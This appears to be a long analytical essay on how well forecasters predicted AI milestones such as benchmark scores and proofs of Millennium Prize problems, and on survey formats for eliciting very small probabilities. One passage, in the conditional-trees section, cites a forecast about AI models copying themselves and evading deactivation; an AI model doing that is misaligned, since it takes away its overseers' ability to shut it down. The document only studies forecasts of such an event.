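| QuALITY | Best AI score on multiple-choice questions about long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad | Year in which AI first reaches gold-medal level | 2.3% | 8.6% |

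The probabilities averaged 9.7% for superforecasters and 24.6% for experts, so even the outcomes that surprised them were not, on average, given near-zero chances. Participants forecast a range of scores or dates rather than a single yes-or-no probability, so a figure such as 7.2% is presumably the chance they gave to a score at least as high as the actual one. If a forecaster is perfectly calibrated, such figures are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 100%, so half should be below 50% and a tenth below 10%. The experts' 43.5% on QuALITY is therefore unremarkable, but the superforecasters' 2.3% on the Olympiad is surprisingly low.

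### Four surprises, one cause

Multiplying the superforecasters' four figures gives about 1 in 32,000, and multiplying the experts' gives about 1 in 500. Neither product measures how badly the group did, since even four ordinary results of 50% each multiply to 1 in 16. Even if the questions were independent, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have a 0.8% chance of getting a product as small as the superforecasters' and a 13% chance of getting one as small as the experts'.

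The questions weren't independent either, because one better model, OpenAI's GPT-4, had raised the record scores on both MMLU and MATH. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose research group created MATH, reported in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) that GPT-4 held the MMLU record in June 2023 and that a version of it with extra training in mathematics held the MATH record.

Suppose a forecaster in 2022 gives a 10% chance that AI progress will be fast. If it is fast, each of four milestones has an 80% chance of arriving on time, and if it isn't, each has a 2% chance. The forecaster's probability for each milestone is then 9.8%, almost exactly the superforecasters' average. If the milestones were independent, the chance of all four arriving on time would be about 1 in 11,000. Here it is about 1 in 24, because fast progress would make all four likely.

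On these assumptions, the first milestone to arrive should raise the forecaster's probability of fast progress from 10% to 82%, and the probability of each remaining milestone from 10% to 66%, so the other three are not very surprising. The XPT results are good evidence that superforecasters misjudged the pace of AI, but they are much weaker evidence than four independent errors on small probabilities would be.

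### Fifty per cent on MATH, three years early

Steinhardt had seen the same kind of miss before the XPT ended. In August 2021 his group set up a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy, to predict the best AI scores on four tests each June from 2022 to 2025. The best score on MATH was then 6.9%. Forecasters predicted 12.7% for 2022 and just over 50% for 2025, and Steinhardt found the 2025 forecast surprisingly high. He reports in *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022) that the best score in June 2022 was 50.3%.

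Google published that result on the day the forecasts came due. If it had published a day later, the record would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have looked too high instead of too low. This sensitivity to the cut-off date is a reason not to draw strong conclusions from any one question.

The forecasts for the other three tests were closer. On MMLU, AI scored about 68% instead of the predicted 57.1%, again far outside the range forecasters thought likely. AI did somewhat better than predicted at recognising actions in videos, and somewhat worse at classifying images altered to fool it.

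Hypermind's software caused some of the error, because on some questions it limited how wide a range people could enter. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought there was a 40% chance that a wider range would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% interval. But he was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have exceeded the score he gave only a 5% chance of being reached. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, about $2,500 to forecast MATH scores for 2026 with no such limit. The group gave only about a 25% chance that AI would beat 50.3% by then, a score AI had already reached in 2022.

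A reader of Steinhardt's results suggested looking at how scores on other tests had changed soon after release. On the language test LAMBADA, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. A forecaster who had collected a few dozen such histories in 2021 could have estimated roughly how often scores jump this much, and probably wouldn't have given such a jump on MATH so low a probability. The reader admitted that this was easy to say afterwards.

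Some forecasters avoided a similar miss the next year. In July 2022, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. The MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, so both were close to the middle of the range he expected. Metaculus users did slightly better, but Hypermind's forecasters again missed badly on MMLU.

Some XPT superforecasters seem not to have heard about the June 2022 result in time. In the tournament's first stage, their group gave only a 5% chance that AI would exceed 55% on MATH in 2024, although AI had already passed 50%. They raised their forecasts sharply once they learned of the result. A low probability like this reflects outdated information more than any view about what AI can do, and forecasters can avoid it by checking the current record before answering.

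### Forecasts that expected too much

XPT participants made the opposite mistake about climate technology, overestimating its progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year. The median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million tonnes and the median expert 0.60 million, which were 32 and 60 times the actual amount.

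The experts expected more change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. They gave the Olympiad result nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Across all 38 questions, though, FRI found the two groups about equally accurate. Individual participants, expert or not, did not beat a simple rule that forecasts no change or one that extends the current trend. FRI attributes this partly to the many unlikely events in the question set that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. It may have beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

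A rule that always predicts no change looks accurate on any set of unlikely events until one of them happens. Its success still shows that most events given small probabilities in the XPT did not occur, and such events rarely get written about.

Suppose forecasters give each of 200 independent AI milestones a 5% chance, and 5% is the true chance. About ten will happen, and a journalist can truthfully report ten achievements that forecasters had thought only 5% likely. If the true chance had been 10%, about twenty would have happened, and the journalist could have written the same article. To tell the two cases apart, a reader needs to know how many milestones did not happen. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

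FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, shows how much the answer depends on which forecast one picks. When it appeared in late 2024, AI could solve 2% of the problems. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), the feeling at the launch was that AI wouldn't exceed 5% for years, but within months it had reached 10% to 25%. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that 421 survey respondents gave a median forecast of 40% around the start of 2025 for the end of that year, and the result was 40.7%. Metaculus' question *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?*, which drew 293 forecasters, resolved no.

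The same survey covered several other outcomes for 2025.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Score on Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Score on OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Share of Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | about 0.6% |
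| Chance that OpenAI raises its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high | 30% | It did |

Some of these forecasters' predictions were too high and others were too low. The forecasters were also an unusual group, because the organisers had recruited them mainly through social media and an AI newsletter. Half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, so their good record on FrontierMath can't be generalised to AI researchers as a whole. The survey also provides no evidence about near-zero probabilities, since the lowest probability in it was 30%.

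That 30% figure was wrong mostly because respondents doubted that a language model could do much to help a non-expert make a weapon. Epoch AI notes that an FRI study of biological risk, published earlier in 2025, found that superforecasters and biology experts had also drastically underestimated how much models could help.

### Who expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis?

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture with consequences for how prime numbers are distributed, is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for a solution to each since 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one before 2026.

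On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to a second Millennium Prize problem. The solution, described in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), showed that the equations of fluid flow can break down. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day, according to Kai Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).

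Three years earlier, ESPAI respondents had given even odds that this kind of achievement would come within 27 years, and theorems good enough for the top mathematics journals within 22. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reports that in August 2026 the Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt conceded a bet on a similar question.

Forecasting platforms were closer on some questions than on others. In November 2025, 61 forecasters on Metaculus gave a median date of September 2031 for the next solution to any Millennium problem, whoever found it, and a 25% chance of a solution before October 2028. The Navier–Stokes solution came early, but well within the range they thought possible. For the Riemann hypothesis, the median of 21 forecasters was December 2059. Forecasters moved their estimate much earlier during 2026 but still missed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher whom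 Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, wrote that they had the date at 2035 a week before the announcement.

AI developers were surprised too. *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (Anthropic, 10 August 2026) describes asking Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis as "an unreasonable challenge". Claude failed, though it made progress on a related problem. On 1 September, OpenAI had a new model attempt all six open Millennium problems. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). In October, OpenAI announced 722 manuscripts, each solving a well-known open problem. Häggström (2026) recalls in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that even after this announcement, the November proof came as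 a huge surprise.

Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, came closer than most. In the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he gave a 40% chance that AI would solve or help to solve a Millennium problem by 2030, about twice the median of either the panel's experts or its superforecasters. His biggest influence was a remark in early 2025 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company might be a year and a half from solving one. A solution appeared after about that long, though from a competitor. The remark was impressive, but heads of AI companies make many predictions, and singling out one that came true is the same mistake as singling out the milestones that surprised forecasters.

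#### The same proof, counted differently

The questions people answered differed more than they seem to. The panel's question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute says so, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. To count for 2027, a solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025. Mayland put only 2% on 2027, and doubts about AI played no part in his forecast. His near-certainty that 2027 was too early remained correct after AI had solved two of the problems.

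Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* also requires publication in a prestigious journal, and its *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* counts only a proof by OpenAI. The table lists both markets with the survey and panel questions.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Probability or date | Do the 2026 proofs count? |
|---|---|---|---|
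| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | A leading laboratory could build AI that does it within a year | 50% after 27 years | Yes |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2025 | AI solves a Millennium problem or substantially helps, and the Clay Institute accepts the solution | About 20% by 2030 | In late 2028 at the earliest |
| Manifold, October 2025 | A prestigious journal publishes a proof of the Riemann hypothesis | 3% for AI alone and 8% for a human with AI, by 2028 | Only if a journal publishes in time |
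| Manifold, December 2025 | OpenAI publishes the first proof of the Riemann hypothesis before 2027 | 5% | No, Anthropic's came first |

The event in the last row, which was given 5%, did not happen as worded, though a list of forecasts that AI overturned would probably include it. The third row could also end in "no proof", which traders gave 86%, because no journal can easily referee an explanation of more than 250,000 pages. If one does referee it, the traders will have to decide whether Alpöge's patient prompting makes the proof a collaboration or the work of an AI model. On the panel's question, the Clay Institute took seven years to recognise the first solved problem. The same delay would push recognition of the 2026 proofs past 2030, and everyone who gave a low probability for that year would score well.

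The question with the strictest wording, Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), required an AI "operating independently" and publication in a peer-reviewed journal. In January 2025, 14 forecasters gave this a 39.3% chance of happening before 2030. By June 2026, three months before the Navier–Stokes solution, the forecast had fallen to 26.5%, with 17 forecasters. With so few people, one or two newcomers could account for the drop.

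Thin markets can also give inconsistent probabilities. In July 2025, Manifold's *Will some Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI before 2032?* stood at 35%. Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem* stood at 50%, even though its deadline was two years earlier. The first market had only 11 traders. Its terms may also explain part of the gap, since it requires that AI be the principal solver and that a journal publish the result.

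Some correct forecasts are as uninformative as those that failed. In December 2025, traders in Manifold's market *Will an AI model write the proof to the Riemann Hypothesis* gave a 1% chance that this would happen by the end of the year. It didn't happen, but with only weeks left, that was easy to predict. Manifold's 1% minimum for limit orders may also have hidden a much lower estimate.

Published percentages can even measure something other than the probability readers have in mind. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* describes FRI's panel of 339 experts, who considered scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. FRI reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. *A major flaw* (2025) points out that the experts had instead estimated what percentage of panel members would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description. Suppose an expert thinks rapid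 progress has a 1% chance, but expects a fifth of the panel to choose "rapid" even if progress is only moderate. That expert would answer about 21% rather than 1%.

### Late, narrow or impossible

A small probability for a milestone that then happens can come from at least three different errors. The forecaster may have expected the milestone later than it came, been too sure of the date, or wrongly thought the milestone could not be reached. All three errors can produce the same probability for a single early date.

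| What the forecaster believes | Within 3 years | Within 20 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds after 27 years, with a wide spread | 0.35% | 32% | 87% |
| About 10 years away, give or take 2.5 | 0.26% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 95% sure that it can never happen, and otherwise equally likely in any of the next 50 years | 0.30% | 2% | 5% |

The first row uses a gamma curve with a shape of 3 and the median that ESPAI's respondents gave for famous mathematics problems. The second uses a normal curve. If the milestone arrives in year three, all three forecasters will have given that outcome a probability of about 0.3%, but they should revise their forecasts differently. The first forecaster should bring forward the dates of similar milestones. The second, whose central date was better than the first's, should mainly widen the range. The third should recheck everything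 else they have ruled out.

A median date alone doesn't show which error someone made. If the median is 27 years away, the chance of arrival within three years is 7% on a gamma curve with a shape of 1, and 1.5% with a shape of 2. If a respondent held the first view in 2023, the events of 2026 hardly refuted it, because things with a 7% chance happen fairly often. The 2059 date for the Riemann hypothesis is just as hard to judge without the rest of the distribution.

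Steinhardt and the XPT's AI experts gave similar median forecasts for the 2024 MATH score, 80.7% and 80%. Comparing their forecasts therefore shows the effect of excessive narrowness almost separately from any error in the median. Steinhardt gave a 5% chance to scores above 97.5%, while the experts gave the same chance to scores above 95%. In August 2023, Metaculus users put the chance of a score above 97.5% at 7% and above 95% at 15%. By those estimates, the experts were about twice as likely as Steinhardt to be badly wrong. Steinhardt attributed the difference to having practised calibration more. The superforecasters' forecasts for the same year were too narrow and also had too low a median.

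Wrong judgements that a milestone is out of reach are recorded less often, because people seldom enter them as forecasts. When Steinhardt's group released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what AI could do. Similarly, some people wrongly expected AI to stay below 5% on FrontierMath for years. People who believe a milestone is out of reach have no reason to look for a way to achieve it, so they are unlikely to notice when one appears. Such judgements are sometimes right for the period that matters, however. Claude's attempt on the Riemann hypothesis in August 2026 failed, and a forecaster who gave it a tiny chance of success that week would have been correct.

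The benchmark evidence suggests that forecasters mainly misjudged how fast AI would progress and how wide their forecast ranges should be, and some corrected these errors within a year of seeing the first results. For famous unsolved problems, forecasters had no early series of scores to learn from, because a proof either exists or doesn't, and attempts can keep failing until shortly before one works.

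### Bostrom's verdict, due by 2030

The next group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

A "yes" would favour the experts' 9% over the superforecasters' 1% by nine to one, but a "no" would do little to settle which forecast is better, because it would favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91. It would take about 26 independent questions of this kind, all ending in "no", to balance a single "yes".

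Superforecasters had reason to raise their 1% forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2030 well before that year. In the earlier example, they gave fast progress a 10% chance. If they also thought AGI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2030 with fast progress and almost none without it, their forecast would have been 1%. Once the four test results had convinced them that progress was fast, they should have raised it to about 10%, close to the experts' initial forecast. A similar revision is harder to justify for extinction. FRI found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks, so the benchmark results give little guidance on whose extinction forecasts to trust.

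Wording will also matter here, because the question depends on whether Bostrom publicly affirms that artificial general intelligence exists, and the term has no agreed definition. He might affirm it while most researchers still deny it, or hold back long after they have accepted it. A superforecaster could have reached 1% by doubting the technology, or by doubting that a careful philosopher would say so in time.

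## Which ways of asking give better answers about unlikely AI events?

XPT participants gave their probabilities as percentages, with no examples for comparison. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the tournament had "largely papered over" the choice of scale and the use of reference events. Some other ways of asking reduce particular errors, but several of these create new ones. Most of the evidence for these alternatives comes from medicine, everyday risks and short-run forecasts.

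### Writing a small number down

The "1 in X" format is meant to keep people from rounding small percentages to 0% or 1%. Someone who thinks the chance is 0.02% can write 1 in 5,000 and avoid decimals. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests that frequencies may be more useful than percentages below 1% for this reason. It also warns against comparing "1 in X" figures with different denominators, because readers may think 1 in 700 is a bigger chance than 1 in 500 since 700 is the larger number. Respondents could make the same mistake when answering and raise X to express more concern.

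A fixed denominator, as in "how many times in a million?", prevents that slip because a larger answer always means a larger chance. But it requires people to imagine a million cases. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes a project in which experts estimated several thousand probabilities about oesophageal cancer. The researchers asked them to picture 100 patients with certain characteristics, which was very hard because the disease is rare in the Netherlands. It must be harder still to picture a million versions of the next decade, with AI causing a disaster in only a handful of them.

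People also tend to think an event is less likely when its probability is given as a percentage than as the equivalent frequency. Someone with a fixed level of worry may therefore give a lower probability when answering in frequencies than in percentages, as the forensic clinicians did. Survey software can reduce this problem by showing each answer in other formats as the person types it, so that 0.02% appears next to "1 in 5,000" and "200 in a million". Showing a number in several formats is standard advice for helping readers, and it could help respondents notice an answer they don't mean.

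A logarithmic scale gives every factor of ten the same amount of space. On an ordinary 10-centimetre line from 0% to 100%, all near-zero probabilities share the first millimetre. On a logarithmic line of the same length from one in a billion to certainty, they take up almost 8 centimetres. *The Improbability Scale*, a proposal from 2005, does the same with a score:

$$IS = -\log_{10}(p)$$

An event that is certain to happen scores 0, and each additional point means the event is ten times less likely. Being struck by lightning in a given year scores 5.4, getting a royal flush in the next five cards dealt scores 5.8, and winning the Powerball jackpot scores 8.1. Someone who thinks an AI milestone is slightly less likely than the royal flush could answer 6, which means one in a million.

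The cancer experts were uncomfortable with a line marked only 0, 0.5 and 1, which gave them little guidance. When they marked several probabilities on the same line, they also seemed to space the marks to look neat. Moving a mark by a centimetre changes the answer by ten percentage points on an ordinary line, but by a factor of eight on the logarithmic line. The lower end of the logarithmic line also matters, because any drift towards the middle would pull answers towards 1 in 1,000 if the line stops at one in a million, but towards 1 in 32,000 if it stops at one in a billion.

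A logarithmic scale has no point for zero, so the survey needs a separate box for "impossible". Averaging scores on this scale gives the geometric mean of the probabilities. For example, scores of 2 (1 in 100) and 6 (1 in a million) average to 4, or 1 in 10,000, while the ordinary mean of the two probabilities is about 1 in 200.

Stan Pinsent, commenting on the research plan by the Forecasting Research Institute and Morris, suggested asking for the order of magnitude first. People would choose between bands such as "1 in 10 to 1 in 100" and "1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000", then narrow down their answer. This might help someone who is hesitating between 1% and 2% and has never considered 0.01%. Unlike a comparison with lightning, it doesn't require any knowledge of lightning.

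This suggested method is untested, and the list of bands could pull answers towards its middle or its end, as other response scales do. Researchers could measure that pull by starting each person at a random band and asking whether the chance is higher or lower. If people who start at 1 in 100 give much higher final answers than people who start at 1 in a million, the answers depend heavily on the starting point. Four such questions are enough to identify one of the nine bands between certainty and 1 in a billion.

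### How lightning helped with bee stings

Reference events are meant to correct a poor sense of scale for small probabilities. In Karger's bee-sting example, Luisa Rodriguez's first guess was at least 20 times too low. With the lightning figure for comparison, her revised guess was within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, around 1 in 50,000.

She reached her estimate by reasoning that lightning now kills very few people and that dangerous allergies to stings are probably a little more common. She knew roughly how the two risks compared, so she could use the lightning figure to judge how large they were. Karger then offered bicycle accidents as another comparison, which she judged more likely than stings. A person can bracket the answer using one reference event that is less likely and one that is more likely.

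Comparing risks on a list worked because respondents knew something about the risks they were placing. Most people can say whether stings kill more often than lightning, but they have no similar grounds for placing AI extinction above or below lightning. Some respondents then seem to use the list as a rating scale and pick its lowest number.

#### Scoring the formats

FRI has been testing different ways of asking for low and middling probabilities in a large experiment led by its collaborator Pavel Atanasov. Karger illustrated the general approach with deaths from lightning and falling fridges. Researchers roughly know how often these happen, so they can ask different people in different ways and see whose answers come closest. By September 2024, the team had forecasts from a few hundred people, and some formats were producing more accurate answers than others. Karger didn't say which, and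 he wasn't sure the result would hold up with more data. He added that nobody knew whether quick answers or long deliberation worked better.

This approach avoids the main obstacle to checking near-zero forecasts. If researchers had to check forecasts one event at a time, they would need about 150,000 independent cases in which the event never happened to support a claim that its chance is below 1 in 50,000. National death statistics already contain millions of cases, so a single answer can be enough to reveal a twentyfold error.

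The choice of score still matters. Under squared error, both of Rodriguez's answers are almost perfect, with penalties below a billionth, but a score based on the ratio between each answer and the truth shows that the second was much better.

The choice of test events also affects which answer format looks best. People tend to overestimate rare causes of death, so any format that pushes all answers down will seem accurate when tested only on rare causes, but it may make answers about more common ones worse. *The Measurement of Subjective Probability* (Haase, Renkewitz and Betsch, 2013) could detect this problem because it compared five formats on events with known probabilities, some low and some moderate. It also varied how severe the events were. Severity is worth varying in tests meant for AI questions too, because a format might work for harmless events but fail for frightening ones.

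Karger sees a parallel between estimating death rates and estimating the chance of unprecedented events, because before the interview Rodriguez knew neither the chance of death by lightning nor the chance of extinction from AI. But only lightning has a base rate, so success with death rates may not carry over. He therefore proposes working up through intermediate questions, such as the chance that a random person will be killed by lightning 50 years from now. The current base rate helps answer that question, but changes in technology make it less reliable.

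The Forecasting Research Institute and Morris describe another intermediate test, in which top forecasters judge how likely events are in simulated worlds. Researchers can calculate the true probabilities in these worlds, even for events that nobody has seen before.

If a format passes all these tests, that would be good evidence that it helps people turn their sense of how rare something is into a suitable number. But their sense of how rare an AI catastrophe is could still be wrong, and no format can correct that.

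### Giving "impossible" its own answer

A survey can separate "unlikely" from "impossible" by first asking whether the event could happen by the deadline. Only people who answer yes are then asked for a probability, and they can't enter 0%, so they can't round one in a million down to zero. The probability question has to accept decimals or "1 in X", because if it accepts only whole percentages, someone who means one in a million must enter 1%, which is ten thousand times too high. People may also agree that almost anything is possible, so a "yes" is less informative than a "no".

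Another method is to define 0% in the instructions. Defining it as certainty that the event will "never" happen is unclear when a question has a deadline, because a researcher may be certain that a milestone won't arrive by 2030 but still expect it by 2060. A clearer definition would be "0% means you are certain that this will not happen by 31 December 2030. If you think there is any chance, however small, enter a decimal."

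People also need a way to answer "never" when asked for dates. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues asked some respondents for the years by which the chance that AI has subjective experience would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, but didn't let them answer "never". A separate question asked for the chance that this would never happen, and the median answer was 10% among AI researchers and 25% among the public. Anyone who gives "never" a 25% chance believes the chance that it will ever happen is 75%, so they can't name a year by which it reaches 90%. About half of the public or more gave "never" at least a 25% chance, yet the public's median year for 90% was 2075. Dreksler and colleagues acknowledge that the missing option may have made the dates too early.

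Asking first for the chance that a milestone is never reached is better than just adding a "never" button, because the software can then skip any date that the answer rules out. A button would leave the ambiguity found in ESPAI, where answering "never" when asked for the year a milestone reaches a 10% chance can mean a 5% chance or none.

#### What a bottom bin hides

Answer bins are quick to fill in and can include an option such as "below 0.1%", but their usefulness for small probabilities depends on where the lowest bins end. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people before and after a talk at Harvard about the danger of superhuman AI. They adapted ESPAI's question on extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, replacing its open box with seven bins. The lowest bin was "Under 5% (very unlikely or impossible)", and they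 used the middle of each bin in their calculations.

| What a person believes | Bin | Value used in the calculations |
|---|---|---|
| It is impossible | Under 5% | 2.5% |
| One in a million | Under 5% | 2.5% |
| 4% | Under 5% | 2.5% |
| 5% | 5–20% | 12.5% |
| 19% | 5–20% | 12.5% |

The bins did little harm at Harvard, where the median among the 89 people who answered both times rose from 50% before the event to 70% after it. The same bins would have distorted ESPAI, because its median answer to the original question, 5%, would have fallen in the second bin and counted as 12.5%. Kestin and Soares note that moving by one bin can mean a change of 5 percentage points near the ends and 20 in the middle. Measured as a ratio, the bottom bin is by far the widest. If the talk had moved someone from one in a million to 4%, a 40,000-fold increase, the survey would have recorded no change.

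Adding bins for "below 0.1%" and "0.1% to 1%" would separate people whose answers fall below 1%. It might also lower everyone's answers, since people who judged psychiatric patients gave much lower probabilities when their scale included small options. Survey designers can avoid most of this effect by asking for a typed number first and showing the small bins only to people who enter less than 1%. The bins then can't influence the first answers, which stay comparable with those from older surveys. Analysts should keep the lowest bin as a range instead of replacing it with its midpoint.

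### Asking about something less remote

It may be easier to get useful information from a question whose answer is 10% than from one whose answer is 0.1%. The simplest way to get answers further from zero is to add later deadlines. The AI sceptics gave a forecast of only 0.1% for 2100, but asking them about the next 1,000 years and a wider set of bad outcomes revealed a concern that this forecast had hidden. However, people often raise their forecasts too little as the period grows, so a long-run answer can't simply replace a short-run one.

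Surveys that use the fixed-probabilities framing could ask for a 1% date as well as the usual 10% date. The three forecasters from the earlier comparison all gave a milestone about a 0.3% chance of arriving within three years.

| What the forecaster believes | Years until 1% | Years until 10% | Years until 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds after 27 years, with a wide spread | 4 | 11 | 27 |
| About 10 years away, give or take 2.5 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
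| 95% sure that it can never happen, and otherwise equally likely in any of the next 50 years | 10 | Never | Never |

The 10% date distinguishes the first two forecasters from each other. The 1% date distinguishes the third forecaster from both of them, and it shows that this person considers the milestone possible, which two answers of "never" would not show.

Some evidence favours fixing the probability and asking for the value, rather than the reverse. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, compared the two formats with 1,147 people recruited online and found the fixed-probability format more reliable. A later account with the same title reports that, in simulations, this format also needed fewer questions to measure forecasters' skill.

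However, the lowest probability in that research was 5%, so it doesn't show that people can give sensible 1% dates. A format can also measure skill reliably even when everyone's dates are too early. ESPAI respondents give much earlier dates in the fixed-probabilities framing, and their 1% dates might be too early.

Questions can also ask about outcomes of differing severity. XPT participants estimated the chance that a tenth of humanity would die and the chance of extinction, which the tournament defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors. Vasco Grilo, another commenter on FRI's plan, proposed adding levels in between, because many forecasters asked about extinction might be imagining the loss of 99% to 99.99% of the population. Even a loss of 99.99% would leave about 800,000 people, 160 times the limit in the definition. Asking about several levels might show forecasters that they had estimated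 the chance of something less severe than extinction.

#### Conditional trees

Intermediate milestones offer the further advantage that forecasters can find out whether they were right. FRI's conditional trees are a way of finding and arranging them. Forecasters start with a distant outcome, such as extinction from AI by 2100, and look for an earlier event that would change their estimate of it. They estimate the chance of the earlier event, and then the chance of the outcome both with and without it. They can repeat this on each branch. For an outcome U and an earlier event Q, the parts combine as follows:

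$$P(U) = P(U \mid Q)\,P(Q) + P(U \mid \text{not } Q)\,P(\text{not } Q)$$

The sceptics, for example, would have raised their forecast from 0.1% to 1% if an independent evaluator had found that AI models could copy themselves and evade deactivation. They gave that finding about a 1% chance by 2030, so the scenario with that finding contributes 1% of 1%, or 0.01 percentage points, a tenth of their total. If 2030 passes without such a finding, their forecast should fall only to about 0.09%.

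So an event that would greatly change someone's mind may still make a poor question if that person hardly expects it. In the same project, the two sides started about 25 percentage points apart, and they expected the best of the short-run questions to close only about one point of that gap. The XPT had a similar problem. Forecasting Research Institute and Morris report that experts and superforecasters agreed on many short-run questions while disagreeing strongly about the catastrophes those questions were supposed to help predict, so the answers to those questions can't show which side is right.

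### When the steps multiply to almost nothing

A chain is simpler than a tree. The forecaster lists the steps that must all happen, estimates the probability of each given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies these probabilities. This replaces one tiny number with several ordinary ones, which people are better at judging. But small errors compound. Ten steps at 80% each give 11%, but if the forecaster is a little too cautious and says 60% for each, the result is 0.6%, about 18 times lower.

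People may also forget to assume that the earlier steps have happened, and judge each step as it looks today. Much of the evidence that makes one step likely may make the next one likely too. For the four milestones that all depended on fast AI progress, multiplying their separate probabilities gave 1 in 11,000, when the right answer was 1 in 24.

A chain of steps also describes only one route to a disaster. Forecasters have to add the chance that AI causes the same disaster in some other way, so every list of steps needs a branch for "any other way".

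People can also make mistakes when they add up the probabilities of separate paths to an outcome. In 13 experiments, Karmarkar and Kupor found that people judged an outcome less likely after learning the probability of every path to it. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves reanalysed those experiments and ran six more in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (2024). They found that a small group of people who gave extremely low answers accounted for much of the effect, and suspected that these people had misunderstood the numbers or combined them wrongly.

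For example, if three routes that can't occur together have chances of 2%, 3% and 5%, the total is 10%, but someone who multiplies them gets 0.003%. These experiments gave people the probabilities instead of asking for them, but in a forecasting survey the software should also do the arithmetic, and analysts should look at the individual answers as well as the average.

Listing many routes to an event can also raise the total probability forecasters give it. If they list ten independent routes and give each 1% because that is the smallest number they ever use, the total comes to nearly 10%.

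### Showing people their contradictions

Software that adds up the parts can also compare the total with the person's direct answer. Pinsent proposed checks of this kind. If someone puts the chance of extinction from all biological causes at 1% and from natural pandemics at 0.8%, the survey would show them that natural pandemics account for 80% of the biological risk and let them change either number. A similar check could show someone that their 2% means 1 in 50 and that they had earlier written 1 in 30 million.

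*Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (2024) suggests that such checks help less than one might hope. Participants first estimated the chance that another person would take some action. They then estimated what chance of success that person expected and the lowest chance they would accept. If the expected chance was clearly above the minimum, the person should act, so participants' first estimate should have been close to 100%.

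About 70% of the judgments were consistent, but nearly 64% of participants were inconsistent at least once. When participants had the chance to revise, 30% did. Their revisions corrected 12.8% of their inconsistent judgments but made 3.5% of their consistent ones inconsistent. If 70% of their judgments were consistent before revision, as in the overall results, then revising corrected about four of every 100 judgments and made two or three inconsistent.

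Asking people to fix contradictory estimates can make their answers consistent without making them more accurate. Someone who gives a 2% chance of extinction from AI and a 1% chance of extinction from any cause can remove the contradiction by lowering the first number or raising the second. Survey organisers should therefore keep both the original and revised answers, so they can see whether people mostly raise or lower their estimates.

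### Rewriting a poor question

A survey might include the question "How likely is it that AI will cause a major blackout in the near future?" with a box for a whole percentage. A researcher could improve this question in eight steps.

1. **Define the event and the date.** The question becomes "By 31 December 2030, will an AI agent take an action that nobody intended and that leaves at least ten million people in one country without mains electricity for 24 hours?" Otherwise one person may answer 20% with a local software fault in mind, while another answers 0% to a machine uprising.
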